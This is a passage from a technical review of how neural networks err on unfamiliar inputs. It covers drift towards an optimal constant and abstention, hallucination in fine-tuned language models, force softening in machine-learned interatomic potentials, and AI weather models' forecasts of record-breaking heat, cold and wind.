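Even the change of direction is probably only partial for moderate shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, use a related idea to detect failures in models that make predictions from tables of data. They fine-tune the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new data while staying accurate on familiar data. Their theorem requires that these two aims change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. None of the ten benchmarks they checked met that condition, though in nine the two aims conflicted less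 for shifted data than for familiar data.

### Choosing a constant that is safe

Since the loss and the labels determine the optimal constant, a designer can try to make it a harmless answer. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where the system may either name the class of an image or abstain. A right class earns +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. If a class has probability p of being right, naming it earns

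p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has p = 0.1 and earns −3.5.

The network was trained with squared loss to predict the reward of every option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. The constant prediction that minimises this loss is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that has drifted all the way to it abstains. A smaller drift is enough. If the predicted reward for the best class starts at +1 and moves towards −3.5, it falls below zero, the predicted reward for abstaining, after 22% of the distance.

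An ordinary classifier trained on the same images does not learn to fall back on abstaining. Abstaining is never the best option for an image whose class is known, so it never appears among the training labels, and the optimal constant gives it a probability of zero. The fallback also depends on the penalty for a wrong class. If the penalty were only 0.1, a blind guess would have an average reward of +0.01, and the constant answer would be to guess.

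On four image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Both earned about the same reward on familiar images, but the reward predictor did increasingly better on unfamiliar ones. It came fairly close to a third system, a classifier whose confidence Kang and colleagues had adjusted using the unfamiliar test data. The comparison does not include the most obvious alternative, a classifier adjusted on familiar data that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%. It therefore shows that the choice of loss changes what a network does with unfamiliar inputs, but not that predicting rewards is the best way to make a network cautious, which Kang and colleagues do not claim.

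### Larger inputs and different inputs

The same network can drift towards a constant and also behave as in the previous section, where ReLU networks continued in a straight line and classifiers became certain far from the data. Changing the content of an input at a fixed size turns its features away from the directions the weights respond to, which brings the output closer to the constant. Enlarging an input without changing its direction magnifies even a weak response. In the example layer, multiplying the unfamiliar features (0.2, 1.99) by 100 raises the output from 5.6 to 65. Images mostly change in content, whereas a single number x can only change in size.

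Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation, so an input made a hundred times larger ends up almost the same as the original. For infinitely wide networks with ReLU-like units, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded for every input. Without one, this average grows without limit for some training sets.

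They tested this on ordinary networks that predict a structural property of proteins. After training on proteins with a small surface area, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation among larger proteins, while networks without it explained 31%. On small proteins, the two kinds did about equally well (59–60% and 58%). Normalisation also helped networks estimate the ages of people from ethnic groups absent from the training data.

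This result does not explain the drift, because a bounded output can still be far from the optimal constant. The drift does not depend on normalisation either, since Kang and colleagues saw the same trends in the features of networks with and without it. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions is responsible. In their theory, a prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels, and the weights depend on how strongly the new input is related to each training input. When an input has very many dimensions and moderate size, these relations are all nearly equal, so different new inputs get nearly the same prediction.

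A network with only one input can also fall back on a constant. *Exactness at Inference* trained 15 GELU networks on x², and 14 of them grew on both sides. In the other network, all the units happened to rise to the right, so on the left the output returned to the final bias term. The paper argues that a constant can be the more dangerous kind of error because it looks plausible. For example, users would notice if a network estimated someone's age as 400, but not if it estimated 35 for an unrecognisable face.

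### Hallucination as a learned default

Language models often give false but plausible answers to questions about things they know nothing about, which is called hallucination. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain these answers in a similar way, with one important change. A language model first learns from a huge body of text and then goes through fine-tuning on a smaller set of questions and answers. Some of the fine-tuning questions concern facts the model never picked up from the text. It cannot easily learn to answer each of them correctly, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions get. The best blind guess is

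P* = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

where sᵢ is the target answer or the reward for example i. The formula is that of the optimal constant, except that it leaves out all familiar examples.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from 2023, on multiple-choice and trivia questions. They judged how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning. They then varied only how they handled the unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning.

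| Treatment of unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning | Answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards |
| --- | --- |
| Correct letters, A to D equally common | All four letters equally |
| Half labelled B, half labelled C | B and C equally |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | Wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for trivia questions | "I don't know" |
| Reward of +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | Guessing |
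| Reward of +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | Abstaining |

The two reward schemes work like the earlier abstention example. A random guess among four letters has an average reward of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

The best evidence comes from a control in which Kang and colleagues gave another model just as many "I don't know" answers but spread them over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. This model answered "I don't know" at about the same rate whether or not it knew the subject. The effect therefore depended on which questions had that answer in the fine-tuning data, rather than on how often it occurred. Hallucination is systematic in that the fine-tuning data let one predict that a model will name somebody instead of saying that it doesn't know. The choice of name may still be random, changing from one sample to the next.

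For longer texts, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a second network that scores answers during fine-tuning. The reward model also has a default for statements it cannot assess. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly had high scores, it gives such statements high scores, and the language model learns to produce more of them. Kang and colleagues therefore trained one reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B. Topics unfamiliar to this reward model were also unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so the texts about them contained many errors and had low scores. For comparison, they trained another reward model on texts written by GPT-3.5.

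| Fine-tuning method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards learned from GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards learned from Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The improvement came mainly from fewer false statements, while the number of true ones stayed about the same or rose. The lower default may not explain all of it, because the texts by Llama 2 also resemble the ones the reward model later had to score, which could make its scores more accurate for familiar subjects too. The experiments cover models fine-tuned for a single task, and the results are clearest for entirely unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when a model has learned part of the answer, as it has for many real questions.

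## Simulated atoms pushed away from their resting positions

To simulate a material, a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats this millions of times. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts these forces. Most of its training examples contain atoms close to their resting positions, where the forces are nearly zero. When a simulation pushes the atoms farther from these positions, the predicted forces tend to be too weak. Researchers can measure this error unusually well because they can calculate a reference force for almost any arrangement of atoms.

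### Where the forces come from

The network takes the positions and chemical elements of the atoms and outputs their total energy E. The force on atom i is the downhill slope of this energy with respect to the atom's position rᵢ:

fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

The potential energy surface is the energy of the atoms as a function of all their positions. Stable arrangements are at its minima. Near a minimum, an atom behaves much like a weight on a spring. At a displacement x, the energy is ½kx² above the minimum and the force is −kx, where k is the curvature of the surface. If a network learns too small a k, it still predicts the right resting position, but its forces are too weak everywhere else.

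The training energies and forces come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT has errors of its own, but the network's errors are measured against it. DFT is also slow. Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* that its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of an interatomic potential, such as the network, grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Ten times as many atoms therefore take about a thousand times as long with DFT, but ten times as long with the network.

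Universal potentials cover nearly the whole periodic table. Researchers trained the early ones on the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. Its calculations start from a plausible crystal and move the atoms to lower the energy until the forces almost vanish. Each step yields a training example, and most steps are close to an energy minimum. The database was built over a decade for other purposes, and as Kaplan and colleagues point out, its structures describe the energy surface only right next to the minima.

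### The softening of the energy surface

Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three early universal potentials (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) on arrangements that were rare or absent in this training data. They reported the results in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024), which *npj Computational Materials* published in 2025.

| Predicted quantity | Cases | Result |
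| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Too low, with few exceptions |
| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in over 90% |
| Energy barrier for a moving magnesium ion | 470 paths | Mostly too low |
| Forces in high-energy structures | 1,000 compounds | Too weak in over 90% |

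An atom at a surface lacks some of its usual neighbours, and a moving ion has to squeeze between other atoms. For the energy barriers to ion movement, the mean absolute error ranged from 0.30 eV (electronvolts) for MACE to 0.49 eV for M3GNet. Ions hop at a rate that depends exponentially on the barrier, so a prediction 0.30 eV too low makes simulated hops at room temperature about 100,000 times too frequent.

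Deng and colleagues call this pattern softening. To measure it, they plot a material's predicted forces against the true ones and fit a straight line. The slope s of this line is the softening scale:

predicted force ≈ s × true force

For high-energy structures of the crystal Li₂B₃PO₈, the slope of CHGNet's predicted forces against the true forces was 0.859. At that slope, a true force of 2.0 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström) is predicted as about 1.72, an error of −0.28, and a force of −2.0 as about −1.72, an error of +0.28. These errors cancel in the average, as they did for the drift towards the mean label in the previous section, here with a mean of zero and λ = 0.141.

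The 1,000 compounds in the last row of the table are crystals that were not in the training data. For each one, Deng and colleagues took ten structures from a simulation at 1,000 kelvin. With all three potentials, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds.

A slope below 1 does not prove that the error is correctable, though. If a model lacks some of the information that determines the forces, the predictions that minimize squared loss vary less than the true forces. The slope is then below 1, but scaling the predictions up increases the squared error. So one has to check whether scaling up reduces the error.

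### Correcting the forces from one structure

Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's energy by a single number c, kept all its weights fixed and fitted c to one high-energy structure of Li₂B₃PO₈. Because the force is the slope of the energy, this multiplies every force by c as well:

E_corrected = c · E, so f_corrected = c · f

On other structures of the same compound, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, so a true force of 2.0 eV/Å now came out as 1.93 instead of 1.72. This implies a c of about 1.12. The mean absolute force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. With all the weights retrained on ten structures instead, the error fell to 0.125 eV/Å.

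Part of the error is therefore correctable. Deng and colleagues describe a considerable fraction of the errors as "highly systematic", which they say explains why universal potentials need so little data for fine-tuning. Their results for the 1,000 compounds support this only in part. If every force were too weak by the same factor, the right multiplier would remove the entire error, but correcting each compound's slope to 1 lowers the mean force error by only about 15%. The split into bias and variance uses squared errors, for which the reduction is about 28% (1 − 0.85²) if the shape of the error distribution stays the same. The forces are thus predictably too weak overall, but a single factor per compound accounts for only a minor part of the error.

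The error not explained by the overall scale is not necessarily random. Retraining on ten structures cut the error for Li₂B₃PO₈ by 34%, so more than the scale could be corrected. But the test structures came from the same simulation as those ten, so this gain may not carry over to other conditions.

Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found errors that no positive multiplier can remove. In some directions, the true energy surface curves upwards, which pushes displaced atoms back, but the predicted surface curves downwards, which pushes them further away. If the true curvature is 0.2 eV/Å² and the prediction is 0.3 too low, the predicted curvature is −0.1, and multiplying it by 1.12 only makes it −0.112.

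Liu and colleagues compared MACE, CHGNet and a newer M3GNet along directions in which the predicted surfaces curved least. When two of the models agreed against the third that the surface curved upwards, DFT confirmed it in 55 of 57 cases, but when two agreed that it curved downwards, DFT confirmed it in only 5 of 56. Such errors can create stable arrangements that do not exist. In LiGe₂S, for example, MACE had two separate valleys where DFT had one. The errors mostly make the curvature too low, as softening does, but their size depends on the direction in which the atoms move, so correcting them takes data about those directions.

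### Why the forces are too weak

Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to training examples with small forces, which provide little information about how steeply the energy surface should rise farther out. But their comparison suggests that model size matters too. MACE, with 4.7 million weights, softened less than CHGNet, which has about 0.4 million and was trained on the same database. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

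MatPES, a newer dataset built by Kaplan and colleagues, allows a better test of the data explanation. It contains about 400,000 structures, mostly snapshots of crystals simulated at 300 kelvin. When potentials with the same architectures as before were trained on it, most of the softening disappeared, and they underestimated the curvature only slightly. MatPES also uses stricter and more consistent DFT settings than the older data, so the choice of structures may not explain all of the improvement.

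Kuner, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *MP-ALOE*, went farther from equilibrium with a dataset of about 910,000 structures. They trained one MACE model on it and another on MatPES. When they displaced every atom by 5% of the average distance between atoms, neither model appeared to soften, and the MatPES model was moderately more accurate. They then stretched and compressed crystals by up to 20% along each axis. The energy should have a single minimum over this range, but the MatPES model produced extra bumps or dips for 14.8% of the crystals, compared with 2.5% for the MP-ALOE model and 0.8% for a model trained on both datasets. Training on structures far from equilibrium therefore helped more with the large deformations than with the small displacements.

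*Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan et al., 2026) varied both model size and training data for two architectures, NequIP and Allegro. The last column gives the average ratio of predicted to true force in high-energy structures. The broad dataset has about 113 million structures, many of them far from equilibrium.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Training data | Predicted / true force |
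| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NequIP, small | 0.6 | Broad | 86.1% |
| NequIP, large | 6.8 | Broad | 97.3% |
| NequIP, extra-large | 32.1 | Broad | 97.9% |
| NequIP, large | 6.8 | Near equilibrium | 96.7% |
| Allegro, small | 1.4 | Broad | 95.3% |
| Allegro, large | 12.7 | Broad | 96.9% |
| Allegro, large | 12.7 | Near equilibrium | 92.8% |

Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that model size, surprisingly, mattered more than broader training data. That holds for NequIP, where going from small to large added 11.2 percentage points and broader data added only 0.6. For Allegro, data mattered more, adding 4.1 points compared with 1.6 from size. The NequIP size comparison also reflects a change in representation, because the large model describes each atom by neighbours within 6 Å instead of 4.5 Å and passes information between atoms more times. The results show that a model can nearly avoid softening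 on this test without much data far from equilibrium, and that a small model can soften despite having such data.

The labels can introduce another systematic error. The older databases apply a correction for strongly interacting electrons to oxides and fluorides of certain metals, but not to other compounds of the same metals. The network then has to fit two incompatible energy surfaces, and adding more structures with the same inconsistency would not fix this. Kavanagh and colleagues consider the inconsistency one reason for the larger energy errors in compounds of vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron.

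Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, question whether near-equilibrium training data cause these errors. They used nine potentials to relax more than 150,000 crystals, starting from the resting positions found by DFT. The resulting energies were often too low, even with a potential trained on structures far from equilibrium. The errors were larger for crystals whose symmetry leaves the atoms more freedom to move.

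But relaxation moves atoms to where the predicted energy is lowest, so the prediction normally falls below its value at the true resting positions. The more freely the atoms can move, the more ways there are to lower it. Even a potential with purely random errors would therefore underestimate energies in this test. The result is a warning for anyone searching for stable materials, but it is weak evidence about why predicted forces are too small far from equilibrium.

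Predictions for defects, one of the weak points in 2024, have also improved. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT (2025)* reports energy errors below 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom for defects in metals and alloys. The best potentials in that study were trained on both near-equilibrium and far-from-equilibrium data.

### Fine-tuning on a biased model's own structures

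Some applications still need extra data. *Prior-guided adaptive local refinement of foundation interatomic potentials (2026)* reports that fine-tuning cut the energy error for clusters of missing atoms in titanium by 81%. The hard part is finding the right structures to train on. Deng and colleagues took theirs from a simulation run with DFT, which requires a lot of computation. It takes less computation to run the simulation with the universal potential and use DFT only to label selected snapshots. The labels are then correct, but the biased potential still determines which structures receive them.

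Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of this bias. They fine-tuned a small MACE model, originally trained on solid crystals, for a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved lithium and cobalt. They compared two methods:

- In naive fine-tuning, they ran five separate simulations with the original potential and fine-tuned it once on snapshots from them.
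- In iterative fine-tuning, they ran one simulation in five stages. After each stage, they fine-tuned the potential on all the snapshots so far and used the new version for the next stage.

Both methods used five nanoseconds of simulated time and up to 50 snapshots. The table gives the root-mean-square energy error, in meV per atom, on 22 independently generated structures.

| Snapshots | Naive | Iterative |
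| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 31 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The first ten snapshots came from the original potential in both methods, and the errors were about the same. After that, the naive method's energy error stayed near 10 meV per atom, while the iterative method's fell to about 6 meV per atom as soon as the data included snapshots from a fine-tuned potential. Force errors barely differed between the two methods and depended mainly on the number of snapshots.

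Softening explains how the bias gets into the data. If a bond behaves like a spring with stiffness k, the typical size of its thermal vibrations is proportional to 1/√k, so a k that is 14% too small spreads the bond lengths about 8% too widely. Wong and Yang observed such a spread in oxygen-hydrogen bonds, and it narrowed after the first round of fine-tuning. Each individual bond length might also occur in an accurate simulation, but the liquid has 197 atoms, so almost every snapshot from the soft potential probably contains too many distorted bonds at once. Adding more snapshots from the same potential would still give the network few examples of the arrangements typical of the real liquid.

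Running the original potential for longer did not help. Wong and Yang fine-tuned another model on 50 snapshots from a single 6.2-nanosecond simulation. Its error was 3.4 meV per atom in its own simulation but 12.3 meV per atom on the independent structures.

The learned representation may also preserve some of the bias. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, fine-tuned a potential in four ways and found that its representation stayed nearly the same each time. Wong and Yang see this as a reason biases survive fine-tuning. It cannot be the whole explanation, because their own iterative models started from the same pretrained potential and still improved.

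The remaining error was still systematic. In simulations run with each model, the predicted energies were too low by an average of about 16 meV per atom for the original potential, about 11 for the naive models and about 5 for the later iterative models.

In a longer, nine-nanosecond simulation, the final naive model also produced false reactions, in which hydrogen atoms left oxygen atoms and bonded to chlorine. An outlier measure called the Q-residual showed that the surroundings of these hydrogen atoms were unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The final iterative model broke no bonds in a simulation of the same length.

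Wong and Yang then tested each final model on the structures from the other's long simulation. On structures from the iterative model's simulation, the naive model had an error of 6.8 meV per atom, close to the iterative model's 6.4. On structures from the naive model's simulation, the naive model's error was 10.5, compared with 4.2 for the iterative model. The naive model therefore did worst on the structures its own forces had produced, and a test on structures from a better simulation would have missed much of the problem.

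Iterative fine-tuning has a weakness too, because a single simulation can miss arrangements that form slowly. The final iterative model underestimated the forces on chlorine atoms in a cluster of chlorine, lithium and cobalt that its fine-tuning data did not include. Wong and Yang therefore suggest combining the methods, with several independent simulations and at least two rounds of fine-tuning.

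## Weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can calculate the right answer for almost any arrangement of simulated atoms, but they can test how a model forecasts unprecedented heat only after a record has been broken. AI weather models have usually underestimated how extreme records would be, though part of that shortfall would appear even if each forecast were the exact average of the possible outcomes.

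An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity over the whole globe and predicts their values some hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to days ahead. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The main alternatives are physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The leading one is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

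### Records beyond the training years

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on events more extreme than those in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. They defined the heat, cold and wind records as the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in those years, for each calendar month in each of about 244,000 grid cells on land outside Antarctica. They checked two times of day throughout 2020 and found 162,751 values above the heat records, 32,991 below the cold records and 53,345 above the wind records. A heatwave that covers many cells for several days counts many times, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

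Over all of 2020, all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The models also forecast fewer records than occurred and tended to miss the same ones.

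The shortfall grew almost linearly with how far an event exceeded the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme training value and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. HRES had no such pattern for cold records and only a mild one for heat and wind. The AI models' heat forecasts were too low in both the tropics and high latitudes, and in different seasons. Heatwaves in these settings have different physical causes, so a peculiarity of the local weather is unlikely to explain the errors.

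But a record-breaking event can still be familiar to the model. A grid cell that reaches 38 °C every July can break its April record at 30 °C, and a global model is also trained on data from hotter places. The GraphCast version used for 2020 had also been trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have been within the range of its training data for that location. Moreover, the network's input is the state of the atmosphere some days before the record, which may have been ordinary.

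### Why a perfect average falls short of records

GraphCast and similar models give a single forecast and learn by minimizing squared error. As the rain example in the first section showed, the best forecast under this loss is the mean of the possible outcomes. Let Y be the temperature that will occur and μ its mean given everything known when the forecast is made. Let p be the probability that Y exceeds a threshold u. The mean combines the outcomes on both sides of the threshold:

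μ = p · E[Y | Y > u] + (1 − p) · E[Y | Y ≤ u]

Subtracting the average outcome above the threshold gives the expected signed error on the selected cases:

E[μ − Y | Y > u] = −(1 − p) · (E[Y | Y > u] − E[Y | Y ≤ u])

This is negative whenever both kinds of outcome are possible. Raising u removes the mildest of the selected outcomes, so their average rises while μ stays the same, and the shortfall grows. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument against interpreting the errors as a cap. The effect is an example of the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only on days when a disaster happened, the forecaster who predicts a disaster every day looks best.

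For outcomes that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average shortfall is

σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (u − μ)/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. Take a record of 40 °C and a forecast with a mean of 38 °C and a spread of 1 °C. The forecast is perfect in the sense that the temperature really does follow this distribution.

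| Outcomes selected | Share of all outcomes | Their average | Signed error of the 38 °C forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 38.00 °C | 0 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 2.3% | 40.37 °C | −2.37 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 0.13% | 41.28 °C | −3.28 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 0.003% | 42.23 °C | −4.23 °C |

Each extra degree of margin adds a little over 0.9 °C to the shortfall. A nearly linear increase therefore doesn't require a cap.

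The size of the effect depends on the forecast. If the mean had been 41 °C, outcomes above 40 °C would have exceeded the mean by only 0.29 °C on average. Forecasts for real records vary in confidence, and some have means above the record while others have means far below it. The derivation therefore shows that selection produces the pattern, but not how much of the measured shortfall is due to selection.

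Selecting record-breaking cases also does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, not an average. Suppose that the simulation and the actual weather are independent draws from the same distribution. When the weather breaks the record, the simulation still averages 38 °C and so falls short by the same 2.37 °C on average. But across all cases with this distribution, the simulation exceeds 40 °C 2.3% of the time, as often as the weather does, whereas the 38 °C forecast never does. Selection thus explains why the shortfall grows with the margin, and the squared loss explains why too few records are forecast.

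### Choosing the cases by the forecast

Zhang and colleagues discuss the forecaster's dilemma and offer a check against it. They compared HRES with a version of GraphCast adapted to operational data, using only cases in which both models forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. An ideal average has no expected error on cases chosen this way, but a single simulation like HRES would be too high on average, because the cases were chosen partly for its high forecasts. The check should therefore, if anything, favour GraphCast, whose forecasts are closer to an average, yet HRES still had the smaller errors.

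This check is good evidence that selection alone did not produce the ranking, but weak evidence for a cap. Requiring GraphCast to forecast a record excludes the cases in which a cap would have kept it from forecasting one. Zhang and colleagues compared the size of the errors, but the cap concerns their direction. This version of GraphCast had also been fine-tuned on data from 2016–2021, which include the test year.

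Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on a coarser grid, with the standard versions of the AI models, and found that the result for heat depended on which dataset the forecasts were compared with. Besides ERA5, they used HRES-fc0, the atmospheric state from which each HRES forecast starts. HRES-fc0 is produced with the same model as the HRES forecasts, a newer and higher-resolution version of the model used for ERA5. In 1,716 cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record, GraphCast's error relative to ERA5 was 1.07 °C and HRES's was 1.31 °C. Relative to HRES-fc0, GraphCast's error was 1.09 °C and HRES's was 0.90 °C.

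The same reversal occurs for heat records that actually happened. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for records identified from ERA5. The paired columns differ only in the reference used to measure the error.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
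| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and evaluated the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, which avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. But selecting records from ERA5 tends to favour cases in which the ERA5 estimate happens to be too high, and those excesses count against only the AI models. Zhang and colleagues noticed that HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 in these cases and suggested the same cause. They also compared HRES with the operational AI models using HRES-fc0 throughout, and HRES still performed better.

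For temperature, which kind of model forecasts records better depends on the reference. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records with every reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. When they instead selected cases in which records were forecast, HRES no longer had this advantage measured against ERA5.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

A forecast of 38 °C can still be useful for judging whether a 40 °C record will be broken if it also gives the probability of that happening. Several newer AI models estimate this probability by producing an ensemble, a set of typically about 50 different forecasts for the same day. If 5 of 50 exceed the record, the forecast probability is 10%.

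The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. In the example above, where the true probability is 2.3%, forecasting that probability scores 0.955 when the record is broken and 0.0005 when it isn't, or 0.022 on average. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is much better on record days but much worse on average. The true probability gives the lowest average score, so exaggerating the chance of a record makes the average worse.

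To judge the predicted temperature as well, researchers use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For an ensemble with one member, it equals the absolute error. A threshold-weighted version counts only thresholds above the record. For example, if the record is 40 °C, a single forecast is 38 °C and the actual temperature is 42 °C, the ordinary score is 4 and the threshold-weighted score is 2, because only the part of the error above 40 °C counts. If the actual temperature is 36 °C, the threshold-weighted score is 0.

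Van Velthoven and colleagues used these scores to compare four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They started with the 1979–2021 records in ERA5 as thresholds, then moved them further out in units of the local year-to-year standard deviation of each month's extreme. The table shows how much lower the AI models' threshold-weighted scores were, measured against ERA5.

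| | At the record, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead | Two standard deviations beyond, 2 days ahead | Observed cases that deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | 18.0–34.4% | 1.9–10.1% | 55.1–61.7% | 28 |
| Cold | 33.7–40.6% | 8.9–16.8% | 20.0–41.5% | 203 |

In two-day forecasts of wind speeds at the record, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better than the physics-based one. The fourth, GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of wind speeds two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the four was still better than the physics-based ensemble.

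The AI models' large advantage for the deepest heat records came mostly from raising fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble gave such records about eight times the probability that their observed frequency justified. On the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2, another Google DeepMind model, had an ordinary CRPS 17.9% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. However, looking only at records favours a system that predicts too many of them. The 28 cases may also represent just a handful of events, since neighbouring cells can belong to the same heatwave.

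The ensembles' probabilities are better evidence about whether AI forecasts are capped near the old record. At this margin above the record, two of the AI ensembles predicted about two-thirds as many heat records as occurred, while the other two predicted more than twice as many. A firm cap would have prevented that surplus, so AI weather models can forecast values well beyond the local record, though they may still have a weaker bias towards familiar values.

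Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found a similar result on a finer grid, this time with HRES-fc0 as the reference. For heat records forecast three days ahead, the Brier score was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 21% better for the operational version of GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

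A simple statistical correction, fitted to two earlier years of forecasts, reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of complete misses to 9–16%, so most of these misses came from a correctable error in the centre or spread of its forecasts. The corrected ensemble still scored worse than the AI models on records, partly because it now predicted too many records.

Here too, the ranking depended on the reference. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record cases and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Three days ahead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records when ERA5 was the reference. By contrast, a GenCast version trained only on ERA5 did best against ERA5 and worst against HRES-fc0 in 2020. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which the AI models had not been trained on directly. WeatherNext 2's score for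 records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead, and 19% better twelve hours later, when the forecasts were for daytime over most land. The station comparison leaves less room for dispute about the reference, but it favours the AI models by a smaller margin.

Wessel and colleagues think that comparing an average with a single simulation explains much of HRES's apparent advantage. This mismatch can explain only part of it, though, because they found that HRES was warmer than the average of its own ensemble in over 80% of heat-record cases. If HRES were interchangeable with the ensemble's members, this would happen only about half the time. HRES shares its model and resolution with HRES-fc0, which may account for some of the difference.

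### A pull towards an older climate

Averaging the error over a whole season is one way to avoid selection. The warm and cold errors of an ideal mean forecast cancel out on average, so the squared loss can't cause a consistent cold bias either.

In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) calculated this error for land temperatures in the northern winters of 2020–2025. They tested Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet, AI models whose training data are centred on the late 1990s.

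| Model | 2 days ahead | 9 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FourCastNet | −0.35 °C | −0.45 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 °C | −0.07 °C |

The forecasts resembled the climate of 15–20 years earlier, and in the eastern United States that of 20–25 years earlier. Landsberg and Barnes interpret this as a pull towards the average of the training data. They cite an earlier test by Rackow and colleagues in which AI models' forecasts were generally too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for a simulated 2049. A fixed cold bias would not change sign. The newer test's forecasts started from an American weather analysis but were compared with ERA5, so differences between those datasets could contribute to the bias.

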